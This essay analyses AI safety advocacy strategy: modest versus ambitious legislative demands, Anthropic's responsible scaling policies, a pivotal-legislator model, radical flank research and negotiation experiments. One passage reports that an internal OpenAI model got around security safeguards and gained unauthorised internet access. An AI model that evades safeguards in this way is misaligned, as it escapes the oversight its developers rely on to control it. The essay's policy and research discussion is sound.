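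The order turned out to be a poor example of the ratchet, because President Trump revoked it after less than fifteen months. The AI safety institute that the Commerce Department set up at about the same time did survive, under a new name. But a small measure gives advocates little to build on if a president can revoke it alone. A statute would have been harder to undo.

A small law can even weaken regulation if it overrides stricter laws. Some proposals for a federal AI law would stop states from making their own, so a weak federal law could cancel stronger rules in California or New York. Amodei wants to prevent this, and Lotz quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Anyone asking for a modest federal law needs to get the clause on state laws right, since it may matter more than anything the law requires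 of companies.

Small requests also fit the way Congress works. It passes few laws, and many of those are huge bills that it has to pass, such as the annual defence bill or the renewal of the Federal Aviation Administration's powers. Legislators attach dozens of minor provisions to these bills. Unlike a ban on superintelligence, a reporting rule can get through this way without a public fight. Congress also passes sweeping laws, such as the Affordable Care Act of 2010, as people who prefer large requests point out, but usually only when one party holds the presidency and both chambers and wants the law badly.

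Time is the most awkward consideration, because both camps appeal to it. The modest camp says that public opinion moves slowly, so if superintelligence might be a few years away, only laws that today's legislators would accept can arrive in time. Soares and Yudkowsky say there is no time to work up through a series of small laws. A Congress lasts two years, so an advocate who expects to have five years will see two or three of them, enough to win a reporting law, learn from it and come back for something stronger. An advocate who expects to have two years gets one attempt. For her, a small law is worth only what it does by itself, and if she thinks that is almost nothing, she should try for the ban even if it is unlikely to pass.

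### Which danger to mention first

Some advocates who want modest requests would also begin the conversation with something the listener already worries about, such as chatbots that befriend children or AI that helps hackers, and work outwards from there. In *AI safety policy won’t go on like this*, a response to Leicht's essay, a self-described outsider complained that the movement still seemed to be only about stopping AI from killing everyone. "Strategies on how not to be killed", the outsider wrote, is "the unsexiest political thing to say".

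An advocate can start with hacking without hiding the risk of extinction, provided she gets to it in the same meeting. She could spend ten minutes on hacking and then explain that the AI's developers can't reliably control it either, which leads naturally to the topic of extinction. The official would have nothing to forgive her for later, so she would avoid the trap Samin described. She would still fall into it if she saved extinction for a second meeting that never happened.

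This approach also depends on choosing a familiar harm whose remedy the advocate wanted anyway. Outside testing, incident reports and an independent regulator would help with both hacking and loss of control. An age limit for chatbots might be a good law, but it does nothing about superintelligence, so an advocate who spends two years winning it has mostly helped a different cause.

### What became of responsible scaling policies

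Responsible scaling policies, the conditional promises that Leahy and Alfour attacked in 2023, are the most ambitious test of the modest approach. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into levels. The third level covered models that could help people with limited resources make chemical or biological weapons. Before releasing such a model, the company had to make it hard to steal and hard to trick into giving that help. Anthropic left the fourth level and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it still promised not to train or release a model capable of causing a catastrophe until its safeguards made the risk acceptable.

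Holden Karnofsky, who helped the AI testing group METR develop the idea, explained its appeal in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He thought AI might soon transform the world and that people weren't ready. But he expected that many people who saw less risk than he did could still support a conditional pause. It could therefore win much broader agreement than an immediate pause, which would make good regulation easier to get. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

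In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that he expected the policies to be useful whether or not demand for regulation grew. If it did, lawmakers could treat the companies' promises as a minimum. If it didn't, the promises might be the best anyone could get. He says getting companies to stop voluntarily was never a core goal. METR's original proposal let a company continue if less careful rivals were racing ahead, as long as it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

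A conditional promise, such as a company's promise to pause if its AI develops dangerous abilities, can attract a broad coalition because people can support it without agreeing on when the condition will be met. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away gives up nothing by signing, while someone who expects it in three years thinks she has secured a pause. They don't have to settle their disagreement until the dangerous abilities get close, and by then the company has much more money at stake.

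The early results were good. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring companies to publish such frameworks. Anthropic put its third-level safeguards in place in May 2025. Karnofsky, who by then worked at the company, believes its models would have been easier to trick into helping with weapons if the policy hadn't forced many departments to cooperate on the problem.

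The higher levels went badly. Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed a line, and to use that moment to persuade governments to act. But its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, and even a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high. Security was also a problem, because protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible", according to a report by the research organisation RAND that Anthropic cited. Karnofsky thought the company could meet such requirements in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by doing something about as drastic, and he didn't think that would be a good idea for Anthropic.

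In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says it will not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The other is when every competitor near that level can make a strong case that its own models are safe, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

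Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* listed a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous among those the company had abandoned. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus before he heard the Sirens. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. That may be so, but the coalition had included people who believed in the stricter version. Another commenter said that many people had relied on that version when making career decisions. Karnofsky guessed that such claims were partly true but said he had seen few specifics.

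Both leading companies have since slowed down anyway. According to Lotz, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model until at least January. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a frontier model to help improve later ones, far fewer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei has proposed. Amodei calls these steps voluntary, so Anthropic can reverse them.

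The modest camp can cite responsible scaling policies, which produced real safeguards and shaped several laws. But their strongest promise lasted only until keeping it looked likely to be very expensive. This weakness can carry over into law. One commenter noted that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a company to have a safety framework and follow it, and asked what that achieves if the company can rewrite the framework to require little.

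The policies also took up effort that could have gone elsewhere. The critic who recalled the talk of masts guessed that about 60% of the AI safety community's talent and money had shifted to plans of this kind, though another commenter thought this was too high. Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. Political will to slow AI had fallen well short of his hopes, which he considered even worse news for people who wanted an immediate pause. He defended asking for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain" because he thinks partial measures do reduce the danger. He rejects the idea that humanity is almost certainly doomed unless safety measures improve dramatically. People who accept that idea will see much less value in what the policies achieved.

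Another commenter objected that Karnofsky was treating political will as something no one could influence. The commenter argued that there would be more of it if Amodei said loudly that a pause was possible and desirable.

### The pivotal vote

In 1978, the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal published a simple model that helps show what each side assumes. It explains how an official who controls what goes on the ballot can get voters to approve a larger budget than they want. The same reasoning applies to a legislator whose vote decides whether an AI bill passes.

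Put every possible policy on a scale of strictness from 0 (no rules at all) to 10 (a ban on superintelligence). Call the present law q, for the status quo, and call the policy that the pivotal legislator likes best m. He prefers whatever is closest to m, and he has to accept or reject a proposal x as it stands. He accepts it only if it is at least as close to his ideal as the present law is:

|x − m| ≤ |q − m|

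Suppose the present law is at q = 1 and the deciding voter's ideal is m = 3. The law is 2 points below his ideal, so he accepts any proposal up to 2 points above it, which is 5. If an advocate proposes 6, he votes no and the law stays at 1. She would have done better to propose 5, even if she wanted 10.

When the legislator wants stricter rules than the present ones, the strictest proposal he will accept is 2m − q, where m is his ideal and q is the present law. Every point the advocate adds to m therefore raises that limit by two. If q is 1 and a frank briefing about extinction moves his ideal from 3 to 5, the limit rises from 5 to 9. Once m reached 5.5, he would even vote for a ban. He would much prefer something weaker, but the present law would be just as far from his ideal as the ban.

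The formula also shows more precisely how a small win might block a larger one. A new law raises q, which lowers the limit, because a legislator who is less unhappy with the present law has less reason to accept a strict one.

| What happens | q | m | Strictest proposal that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| A frank briefing persuades him | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| A frank briefing puts him off | 1 | 2 | 3 |
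| A law of strictness 3 passes first | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| That law passes, then the briefing persuades him | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| That law passes and its results win him over | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

If the advocate had taken the full 5 at the start, a later briefing that moved his ideal to 5 would gain her nothing, because he would already have what he wanted. But a small law can raise the limit, only if it changes his mind enough to raise m by more than half as much as it raises q. A law that creates an office to bring him alarming test results might do that, but a law that only produces reports nobody reads would not.

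In practice, the advocate has to guess m. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, so that the limit is 3, 5 or 7. A proposal of 3 is certain to pass and gains 2 points. A proposal of 5 passes two times in three and gains 4 points when it does, for an average of about 2.7. A proposal of 7 gains 6 points one time in three, for an average of 2. She should therefore propose 5 rather than the safer 3. If she thinks that nothing below 7 would prevent extinction, only 7 is worth anything to her, and she should propose it even though it will probably fail.

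The model leaves out a good deal. An advocate can't present a legislator with a take-it-or-leave-it choice, because committee chairs and party leaders decide what comes to a vote. A legislator who is free to amend the bill will change any proposal to 3, and a briefing that moves his ideal to 5 will then produce a law of 5 rather than 9. A failed proposal does no harm in the model, although the modest camp worries mainly about lost credibility and newly organised opponents. The model also assumes that the legislator learns nothing from the request. A large request could lower m if it makes him doubt the problem itself, a reaction that psychologists call solution aversion. m could also fall if, as Soares believes, he concludes from a small one that the danger can't be serious. Finally, a single scale can't represent the possibility that a narrow law might reduce the danger more than a broad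 one.

Even so, the model is useful because it separates describing the danger from making the request. The reply about the frank briefing supports telling the legislator everything the advocate believes about the danger, but it doesn't justify asking him for a 10 that afternoon. She can follow the best advice of both camps by describing the danger fully, finding out how far he has moved, and then asking for the most he will accept. She may get only one meeting, though, and he may need months to change his mind.

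### Whether one party can own the issue

In the United States, a pivotal legislator is hard to identify because a bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and then either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. From January 2027, Democrats will control Congress while Trump remains president, so almost any AI law will need some Republican support. Polarisation is therefore one of the strongest reasons for caution. If Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, the people whose votes matter most may want fewer rules than they do now. Leicht feared the reflex "wait, but isn’t this exactly what the other guys wanted last year", which he thought would defeat any clever reframing.

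The forum writer garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, thinks this fear is mistaken for an issue as popular and prominent as AI regulation has become. Trump backed down on tariffs and on what garrison calls the occupation of Minneapolis, despite intense partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular and the criticism hurt him. Biden's handling of the border was also unpopular, and Republican attacks didn't make him want to loosen it further. When Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which track cars by their number plates, many right-wing users shared his post approvingly, with comments like "Bernie sucks, but this is based". garrison argues that taking up a popular cause improves a politician's image without hurting the cause.

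These examples show that partisan pressure can work, but they were chosen to make that point, and pressure has failed in other cases. Large majorities of Americans have supported background checks on all gun sales for years, and Congress still hasn't required them. Tariffs and the Minneapolis operation were also Trump's own policies, with harms that voters could see, and he could end the criticism by stopping them. A freeze on frontier AI would require him to start something that might hurt the stock market, and garrison admits that this will be exceedingly difficult.

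The argument also depends on how much voters care. Leicht complained in 2025 that people supported AI safety rules but gave them no priority, and a president can safely ignore such support. If AI has since become an issue that decides votes, garrison is probably right that partisan campaigners with large audiences help more than they harm. If it hasn't, these campaigners may give Republicans a reason to oppose the rules without making that opposition politically risky.

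Choosing the partisan route also affects what an advocate should ask for. The Affordable Care Act and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 passed without any Republican votes, but both had a Democratic president to sign them. No Democrat can take office as president before January 2029. Someone who thinks superintelligence could arrive sooner has to win over Trump or a good many Republican legislators, so garrison wants funders to support right-wing groups that worry about AI as well as left-wing ones. He doubts that many groups would refuse money from a funder that also funds the other side, since corporations routinely give to both parties.

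## The case for bold and moderate groups working side by side

An advocate with a single meeting has to choose one request, but a movement can make several at once through different groups. One organisation can campaign for a ban on superintelligence while another asks the same legislators for a reporting law. Supporters of this approach think the campaign for a ban makes the reporting law easier to pass.

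Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, compares the inside game and the outside game to a good cop and a bad cop. Inside players build trust with people within an organisation and look for compromises. Outside players build public pressure and are willing to be more adversarial. Douglas was writing mainly about AI companies, but the terms fit legislatures too. They describe how a group seeks influence, not how much it asks for. ControlAI, for instance, briefs members of Congress and their staff in private but wants a worldwide ban.

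### How a bold group might help

A bold group could make a moderate group's proposals seem more reasonable by comparison. A legislator who has just heard a demand to ban superintelligence may find a reporting law mild. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* relies partly on this effect when it argues for getting a pause seriously considered, even if governments end up choosing another policy.

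A bold group could also help by giving officials a reason to settle with a more accommodating group. Coretta Scott King recalled that when Malcolm X visited Selma in 1965, he told her he hoped white people would listen more readily to her husband once they saw the alternative.

The model of the pivotal legislator shows what pressure can do. He accepts a proposal x if it is no further from his ideal m than the present law q is. Now suppose a bold group will campaign against him if he votes no, and he minds this as much as he would mind the law moving c points further from his ideal. He then accepts any proposal for which

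|x − m| ≤ |q − m| + c

If the present law is at 1, his ideal is 3 and c is 1, the strictest proposal he will accept rises from 5 to 6, although his opinion of AI hasn't changed. This works only if the bold group doesn't campaign against him for supporting the moderate bill. If it does, c appears on both sides and cancels out, so the limit goes back to 5 and the group has given him no added reason to compromise.

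AI advocates have begun to make threats of this kind. In October 2026, the campaign group Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). After the midterms, Gage counted 11 candidates whom the groups Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance had targeted, all of whom had lost (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*).

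That record may exaggerate the groups' power, since it was a good year for Democrats and campaign groups can pick races they expect to win. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) thought it unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Even so, incumbents who are worried about losing may respond to the groups before there is better evidence.

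### Radical tactics and radical demands

The radical flank effect is sociologists' term for the way a movement's radical groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations from the 1950s to 1970. He concluded that radical activists had helped the moderate organisations raise money. Waging Nonviolence (2022) cites this result in defence of disruptive climate protest.

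Donations could have risen for other reasons, though, and a rise in donations is not the same as winning votes in Congress. The civil rights radicals also differed from the moderates in several ways. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, defines a group as radical by how legitimate outsiders consider its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. AI advocates need to know the effect of radical objectives in particular, because most groups that want a ban pursue it by lawful means.

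Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, separated demands from tactics in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about one activist group, whose demands and tactics varied, and then about a moderate group, whose description never changed. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The 1,656 participants then rated their support for the moderate group on a 100-point scale, with these average results:

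| What the first group demanded | First group was peaceful | First group was destructive |
|---|---|---|
| A phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| An end to fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Destructive tactics raised average support for the moderate group by about 4 points, while the radical demand raised it by about half a point, which could easily be chance. Similarly, in the animal rights experiment, support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the other group used radical tactics, but didn't clearly change when that group wanted people to stop eating animals. Even the effects of tactics were small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation.

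The most relevant comparison for AI is between two peaceful groups, one with a modest demand and one with a radical demand. The moderate climate group scored 68.4 beside the modest one and 70.2 beside the radical one. So a campaign for a ban probably won't damage a moderate group just by existing, but it may not help much either.

Demands might matter more than this suggests, because the experiment varied them less. Participants rated the destructive tactics 46 points more radical than the peaceful ones, but the one-year deadline only 26 points more radical than the 15-year one. If each point of perceived radicalness raised support as much for demands as for tactics, the one-year deadline should have raised support by about 2 points. The data can't rule that out, since they are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 3. Simpson and colleagues suspect instead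 that the public trusts actions more than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good.

In the animal rights experiment, the radical demand cut support for the group making it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. The public may find a ban on superintelligence less radical, because most people eat meat, but few would have to give up anything they now own or enjoy under such a ban. If so, the group asking for the ban would lose less support, and moderates would gain less from the comparison.

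Participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge makes them more likely to contrast the two. People who hear about the groups months apart may mix them up.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The Fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in the result.

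The rise went along with greater awareness of Just Stop Oil, which makes coincidence less likely. But a United Nations climate summit was under way at the same time, and people who followed news of the protest had probably followed the summit too. The study is also close to the reverse of the AI case, which is about bold demands rather than disruptive tactics. The Labour Party soon adopted Just Stop Oil's demand for an end to new oil and gas licences as policy, and people were angry about the blocked motorway, not the demand.

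### When moderates share the blame

Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, people who read about activists blocking public transport or damaging infrastructure became less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax. The moderate group did not benefit. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and a colleague in which extreme protest made people identify less with causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion.

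In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that a radical flank raised support for moderates in a British campaign over university catering (485 participants). In an American campaign against fracking (455 participants), its only effect was to lower support for the radicals. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive activists became less popular but the wider climate movement did not.

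None of these experiments found that the moderate organisation lost support. But people did turn against the carbon tax, and losing support for a policy would matter more to an AI advocate than losing support for her organisation. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* found no such backlash against Britain's net zero policies after years of real protests, though the effect on support for the climate movement was ambiguous.

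The risk to moderates grows if opponents persuade people that bold and moderate groups are the same. Simpson and colleagues think this could cancel or even reverse the benefit of having both. Johnston found that critics of AI safety are already trying to merge the groups in people's minds by describing its advocates as a single paid influence campaign.

Violence, or even a rumour of it, helps opponents of AI safety advocacy. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown over a threat attributed to a senior member of Stop AI, a group opposed to superintelligence. Stop AI condemned violence, and so did PauseAI, a separate organisation that evidently felt it had to. Leicht expects a mass movement's demands to cause similar trouble, because he thinks it would push unworkable proposals and confuse a debate in which safety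 measures are already popular.

### The pull towards the inside

A movement may need both roles, but nobody assigns them. Douglas thinks people choose between them according to local incentives, and that these incentives draw too many people towards the inside game. For example, he thinks junior safety researchers are too cautious when they criticise AI companies.

Douglas begins with the influence of funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still by far the largest funder of AI safety. One of its largest early grants bought a seat on OpenAI's board, possibly for more than the whole field was then spending on technical safety research. Coefficient Giving has never directly funded advocacy for a pause, and its influential former chief executive now works at Anthropic. Douglas expects the influence of funding to grow as Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation give more.

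Career incentives have the same effect. Young researchers highly value mentors from the leading companies, and Douglas has heard of people applying to safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a job at one. Constellation, a research centre, provides offices for several safety organisations and many company employees. Douglas understands that it once withdrew MIRI's access because it considered MIRI, which wants AI development halted, too much of an outside player.

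Douglas makes clear that some of this is hearsay, but the incentive is real. A researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic risks her own job prospects by criticising it, while everyone shares the benefit of her criticism. The movement therefore probably puts too little outside pressure on the companies, though this doesn't show how large the shortfall is. Newer money has also gone into elections. By Gage's count, political committees that favour AI safety or populist limits on AI spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections, against $27.9 million from their opponents in the technology industry. Electing sympathetic candidates puts outside pressure on the companies, even if few of those candidates want a pause.

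Two weeks before Douglas's post, the blogger Scott Alexander complained of nearly the opposite imbalance. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) objects to the idea that careful companies must "Stop Unilaterally" and that their worried employees should quit to raise awareness. He would prefer a global pause but wants a backup plan in case the race continues. The careful companies would then pause together just short of superintelligence, use their lead for safety research, and release an AI they hope is safe just before less careful rivals catch up. This plan requires careful companies to be in the lead and to have good safety teams, and Alexander thinks the movement is giving it up for a tiny improvement in the chance of a global pause.

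In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that the backup plan is in practice the same as a nationalist plan to win the race. In both, people who are sure they are the good guys build dangerous AI as fast as they can so that others won't get there first.

The quarrel shows a limit of the comparison with good and bad cops, who both want the same confession. A lobbyist who asks for a reporting law and a campaigner who asks for a ban can both want the ban in the end. But an engineer who helps Anthropic stay ahead is working directly against a campaigner who wants Anthropic to stop, so their jobs aren't complementary, whatever the merits of Alexander's plan.

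The clearest advice to play the outside game came from the manager of Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, now a senior adviser at Guardrails Alliance. *I was Zohran’s campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) urges advocates to treat AI safety as a fight against corporate power and to name their opponents openly. That means no longer distinguishing between a good Anthropic and a bad OpenAI. Any law that meaningfully reduced the risk of extinction would also reduce both companies' profits, so advocates shouldn't expect either to support such a law.

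The warning about allies seems sound despite both companies' recent voluntary delays. The post's case for extending the fight to job losses, health benefits and chatbots in schools is less convincing, since laws on these could cut the companies' profits without making superintelligence any safer. The campaign manager also expects the struggle to last decades, but many people who fear superintelligence don't think they have that long.

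The advice makes sense, though, as one half of a division of labour. A left-wing group that attacks Anthropic can frighten Democratic candidates who would ignore a policy institute, and the institute can then offer them a bill. This would do much less to move the Republicans whose votes an AI law will need.

### What moderates have to say

Leahy and Alfour's complaint about the "pragmatic middle ground" is the hardest objection to bold and moderate groups working side by side, because a modest proposal can also make a ban look extreme. They give the example of Amodei, who used responsible scaling policies in 2023 to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

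We can't tell from the flank experiments how large this effect is. Simpson and colleagues had participants rate the first group before they read about the moderate one, so the moderate group couldn't have lowered that rating.

How moderates describe their own proposals can affect how officials see bolder groups. The head of Encode, an advocacy group that supported the AI safety laws in California and New York, called those laws "obviously first steps" in an interview published by Qureshi. Many companies were already writing the safety plans that the laws require, and the head of Encode considered the real gain to be the government's growing capacity to regulate. An official who hears this can support the law without concluding that anyone who wants more is unreasonable.

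One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay compared second-best advocacy to campaigning for a $15 minimum wage while wanting $20, which is honest as long as the campaigner doesn't hide that preference. A moderate AI group could follow the same rule by saying how bad it thinks the danger is and admitting that its bill falls short. If a legislator asked about a ban, the group would say it would welcome one.

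A moderate group could still keep its distance from threats and vandalism. Simpson and colleagues think openly disavowing a bold group might increase the benefit to moderates, which in their experiments came from a difference in tactics. On this evidence, a moderate group can gain from condemning a bold group's methods but would gain little from calling its demand extreme, the criticism that would hurt the bold group most. Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics* also suggests that radical and moderate groups can both benefit from stressing the same grievances.

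Moderates make their offer less attractive when they openly call their bill a first step. An official who feels threatened by a bold group wants to vote for something and be left alone, and the moderates are telling him that he won't be. Opponents will also quote them. The bold group can soften this by thanking the official for his vote and waiting until the next session to ask for more, but protest groups often lack that restraint.

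None of this helps with people who want less to begin with. Amodei considers a halt undesirable, so he can't honestly tell a legislator that he would welcome one. Campaigners for a ban can work with him on an audit law, but they should expect him to argue against the ban.

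## How people respond to large requests and blunt warnings in experiments

Soares expects an official to take a warning more seriously when the request is large enough to match it. Leicht expects an advocate who makes a large request to lose her allies and her next meeting. Psychologists have studied similar reactions for about sixty years, but most of their participants were students or online volunteers who were asked for favours, haggled over goods or read news, not legislators voting on bills.

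### Asking for too much, then retreating

The door-in-the-face technique is to make a request so large that the other person refuses, then ask for the smaller thing one wanted all along. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested it in 1975 on 72 students at Arizona State University. They asked some students only to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and 17% agreed. They first asked others to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years. All of these students refused, and 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. A third group heard both requests described and could choose either. Only 25% chose the zoo trip, so knowing about the larger request made little difference by itself.

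Cialdini and colleagues thought the students felt they should return a concession, because the person asking had come down from two years to two hours. Two further experiments supported this explanation. In one, a second person made the zoo request after the students had turned the first person down, and 10.5% agreed, compared with 55.5% when the same person made both requests and 31.5% when nobody had asked for anything larger. In the other, the first request was about as small as the second, and it did not raise agreement.

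Many well-known findings in social psychology have failed when other researchers repeated the experiments, but this one held up. *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021) compared people who had refused the large request with people who heard only the zoo request and people who first heard a similarly small one. Genschow says in *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?*, written for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that the team approached 410 people at the University of Cologne and found almost the same pattern as in 1975.

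An advocate who asks for a ban on superintelligence and holds to it has little reason to expect this effect, because they make no concession for the official to return. The technique also raised agreement only to the small request. The students in Cialdini's study agreed to give two hours, and nothing in the results suggests that refusing the large request made them more willing to give two years.

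An advocate who wants both a ban and a reporting bill can still use the retreat honestly. She asks for the ban, hears no, and asks for the reporting bill in the same meeting. She needs to add that the bill would not be enough, which makes her concession look smaller and may weaken the effect.

The experiment in which two different people made the requests is discouraging for bold and moderate groups that hope to divide the work. If ControlAI asks for a ban and a policy institute then asks for a reporting law, the institute hasn't made a concession. With only about 20 students in each group, the fall from 31.5% to 10.5% could be due to chance. Still, the students showed no sign of favoring a smaller request because someone else had asked for more, which fits the very small effect of radical demands in Simpson and colleagues' experiments.

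Later researchers have found a much weaker effect than Cialdini did. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) pooled 89 comparisons of what people agreed to do and 53 of what they actually did. The average correlation was 0.14 for agreeing and 0.08 for doing, compared with about 0.35 in Cialdini's first experiment. If about half of participants comply overall, 0.14 corresponds to a rise from 43% to 57%, and 0.08 to a rise from 46% to 54%. The gap between agreeing and doing should worry a lobbyist, because an official can promise in a meeting to co-sponsor a bill and never sign the form.

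*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), an earlier pooling of results, found that the technique worked only when the second request followed quickly and the cause benefited other people. So a legislator who votes down a ban in one session probably won't feel that he owes its supporters a reporting law in the next. The same analysis covered the reverse technique, the foot in the door, in which a small request is followed by a larger one. Its average effect was about as small (0.17 against 0.15), but it didn't fade with delay. For a campaign that lasts years, this slightly favours starting small, though the requests in these experiments were very different from asking for legislation.

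The listener's frame of mind may matter too. The University of Texas at Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes experiments in which about half the participants heard an extreme request to help a good cause, which most refused, and then a small one, such as giving $10. Among them, abstract thinkers were less likely than concrete thinkers to agree to the small request. When participants heard only the small request, a high percentage of both kinds of thinkers agreed. A legislator who has just spent fifteen minutes discussing the future of humanity is probably thinking abstractly. If so, the end of that conversation is a bad time for an advocate to fall back from a larger request to a reporting bill.

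### Opening bids

In a bargain, unlike a favour, both sides expect to end up somewhere between their starting positions. The first offer can then act as an anchor, a number that pulls the other side's offers towards it. In three experiments that Galinsky and Mussweiler reported in *First offers as anchors* (2001), the side that made the first offer, whether buyer or seller, got the better deal. The advantage disappeared when the other side concentrated on its own target, the worst price the opponent would accept, or what the opponent could do if the talks failed. Practised legislators probably think about these things by habit, which would make them hard to anchor.

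*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, by Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, combined 90 studies with 16,334 participants. When the two sides reached a deal, ambitious first offers won better terms than moderate ones by 1.14 standard deviations, a very large effect. But ambitious offers also led to fewer deals, by 0.42 standard deviations, and left the other side less happy with the relationship, by 0.40. By the usual conversion, a drop of 0.42 means that if 80% of moderate offers ended in a deal, about 65% of ambitious ones would. An ambitious offer would then have to be worth about 23% more when it succeeded to break even.

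The gains are also less certain than the drawbacks. Journals tend to publish striking results, and several statistical checks suggested that this had inflated the estimated benefit of ambition. One correction reduced the estimate from 1.14 to 0.56, and another to 0.32. The same checks found almost no inflation in the drawbacks, although the figure for lost deals comes from only seven studies, all of negotiations over a single issue such as price.

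Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two experiments with 2,121 Americans. In one, participants played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Buyers who faced a higher opening price offered more, but they also thought the talks were more likely to fail. Anger at the seller accounted for much of that pessimism.

Buyers who heard higher opening prices made higher offers, but they reported thinking less about the plant's merits. This counts against the popular theory that a high opening price works by making buyers think about what could justify it. A higher offer is enough for someone selling a plant, but an AI advocate also needs the official to still believe in the danger next year, when companies lobby him to weaken the law.

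In the second experiment, participants negotiated the sale of a café and had to settle several issues at once. High opening demands moved buyers' offers less than they had in the sale of the plant. The drawbacks of opening high also seemed smaller, but the difference was too small to be sure. A bill has dozens of clauses and several parties trading over them, so an opening demand may matter less in a legislature than in either experiment.

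Real buyers and sellers face the same trade-off. *Study reveals ideal first offer in negotiations* (2023) describes an analysis of 26 million eBay negotiations by Schweinsberg, Petrowsky and colleagues. Buyers who opened lower paid less when they got the item. The risk of no deal rose steadily as the opening offer fell from 90% of the asking price to 20%, and then levelled off. If officials react in a similar way, an advocate whose request already far exceeds what they would consider loses little by asking for everything she wants. This partly supports the argument that advocates who will meet fierce opposition anyway may as well ask for more. But the risk levels off at its highest point, so this makes sense only if a moderate law would be worth very little to her. An eBay buyer who offends one seller can also try another, but an advocate who offends the chair of a Senate committee has no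 other chair to approach on that committee.

In an earlier paper, *Starting high and ending with nothing* (2012), Schweinsberg and colleagues report two experiments in which extreme offers offended powerful and weak negotiators equally, but only the weak ones tended to walk away. Officials usually have more power than the advocates they meet, so they may sit politely through a request that offends them, and the advocates may leave thinking the meeting went well.

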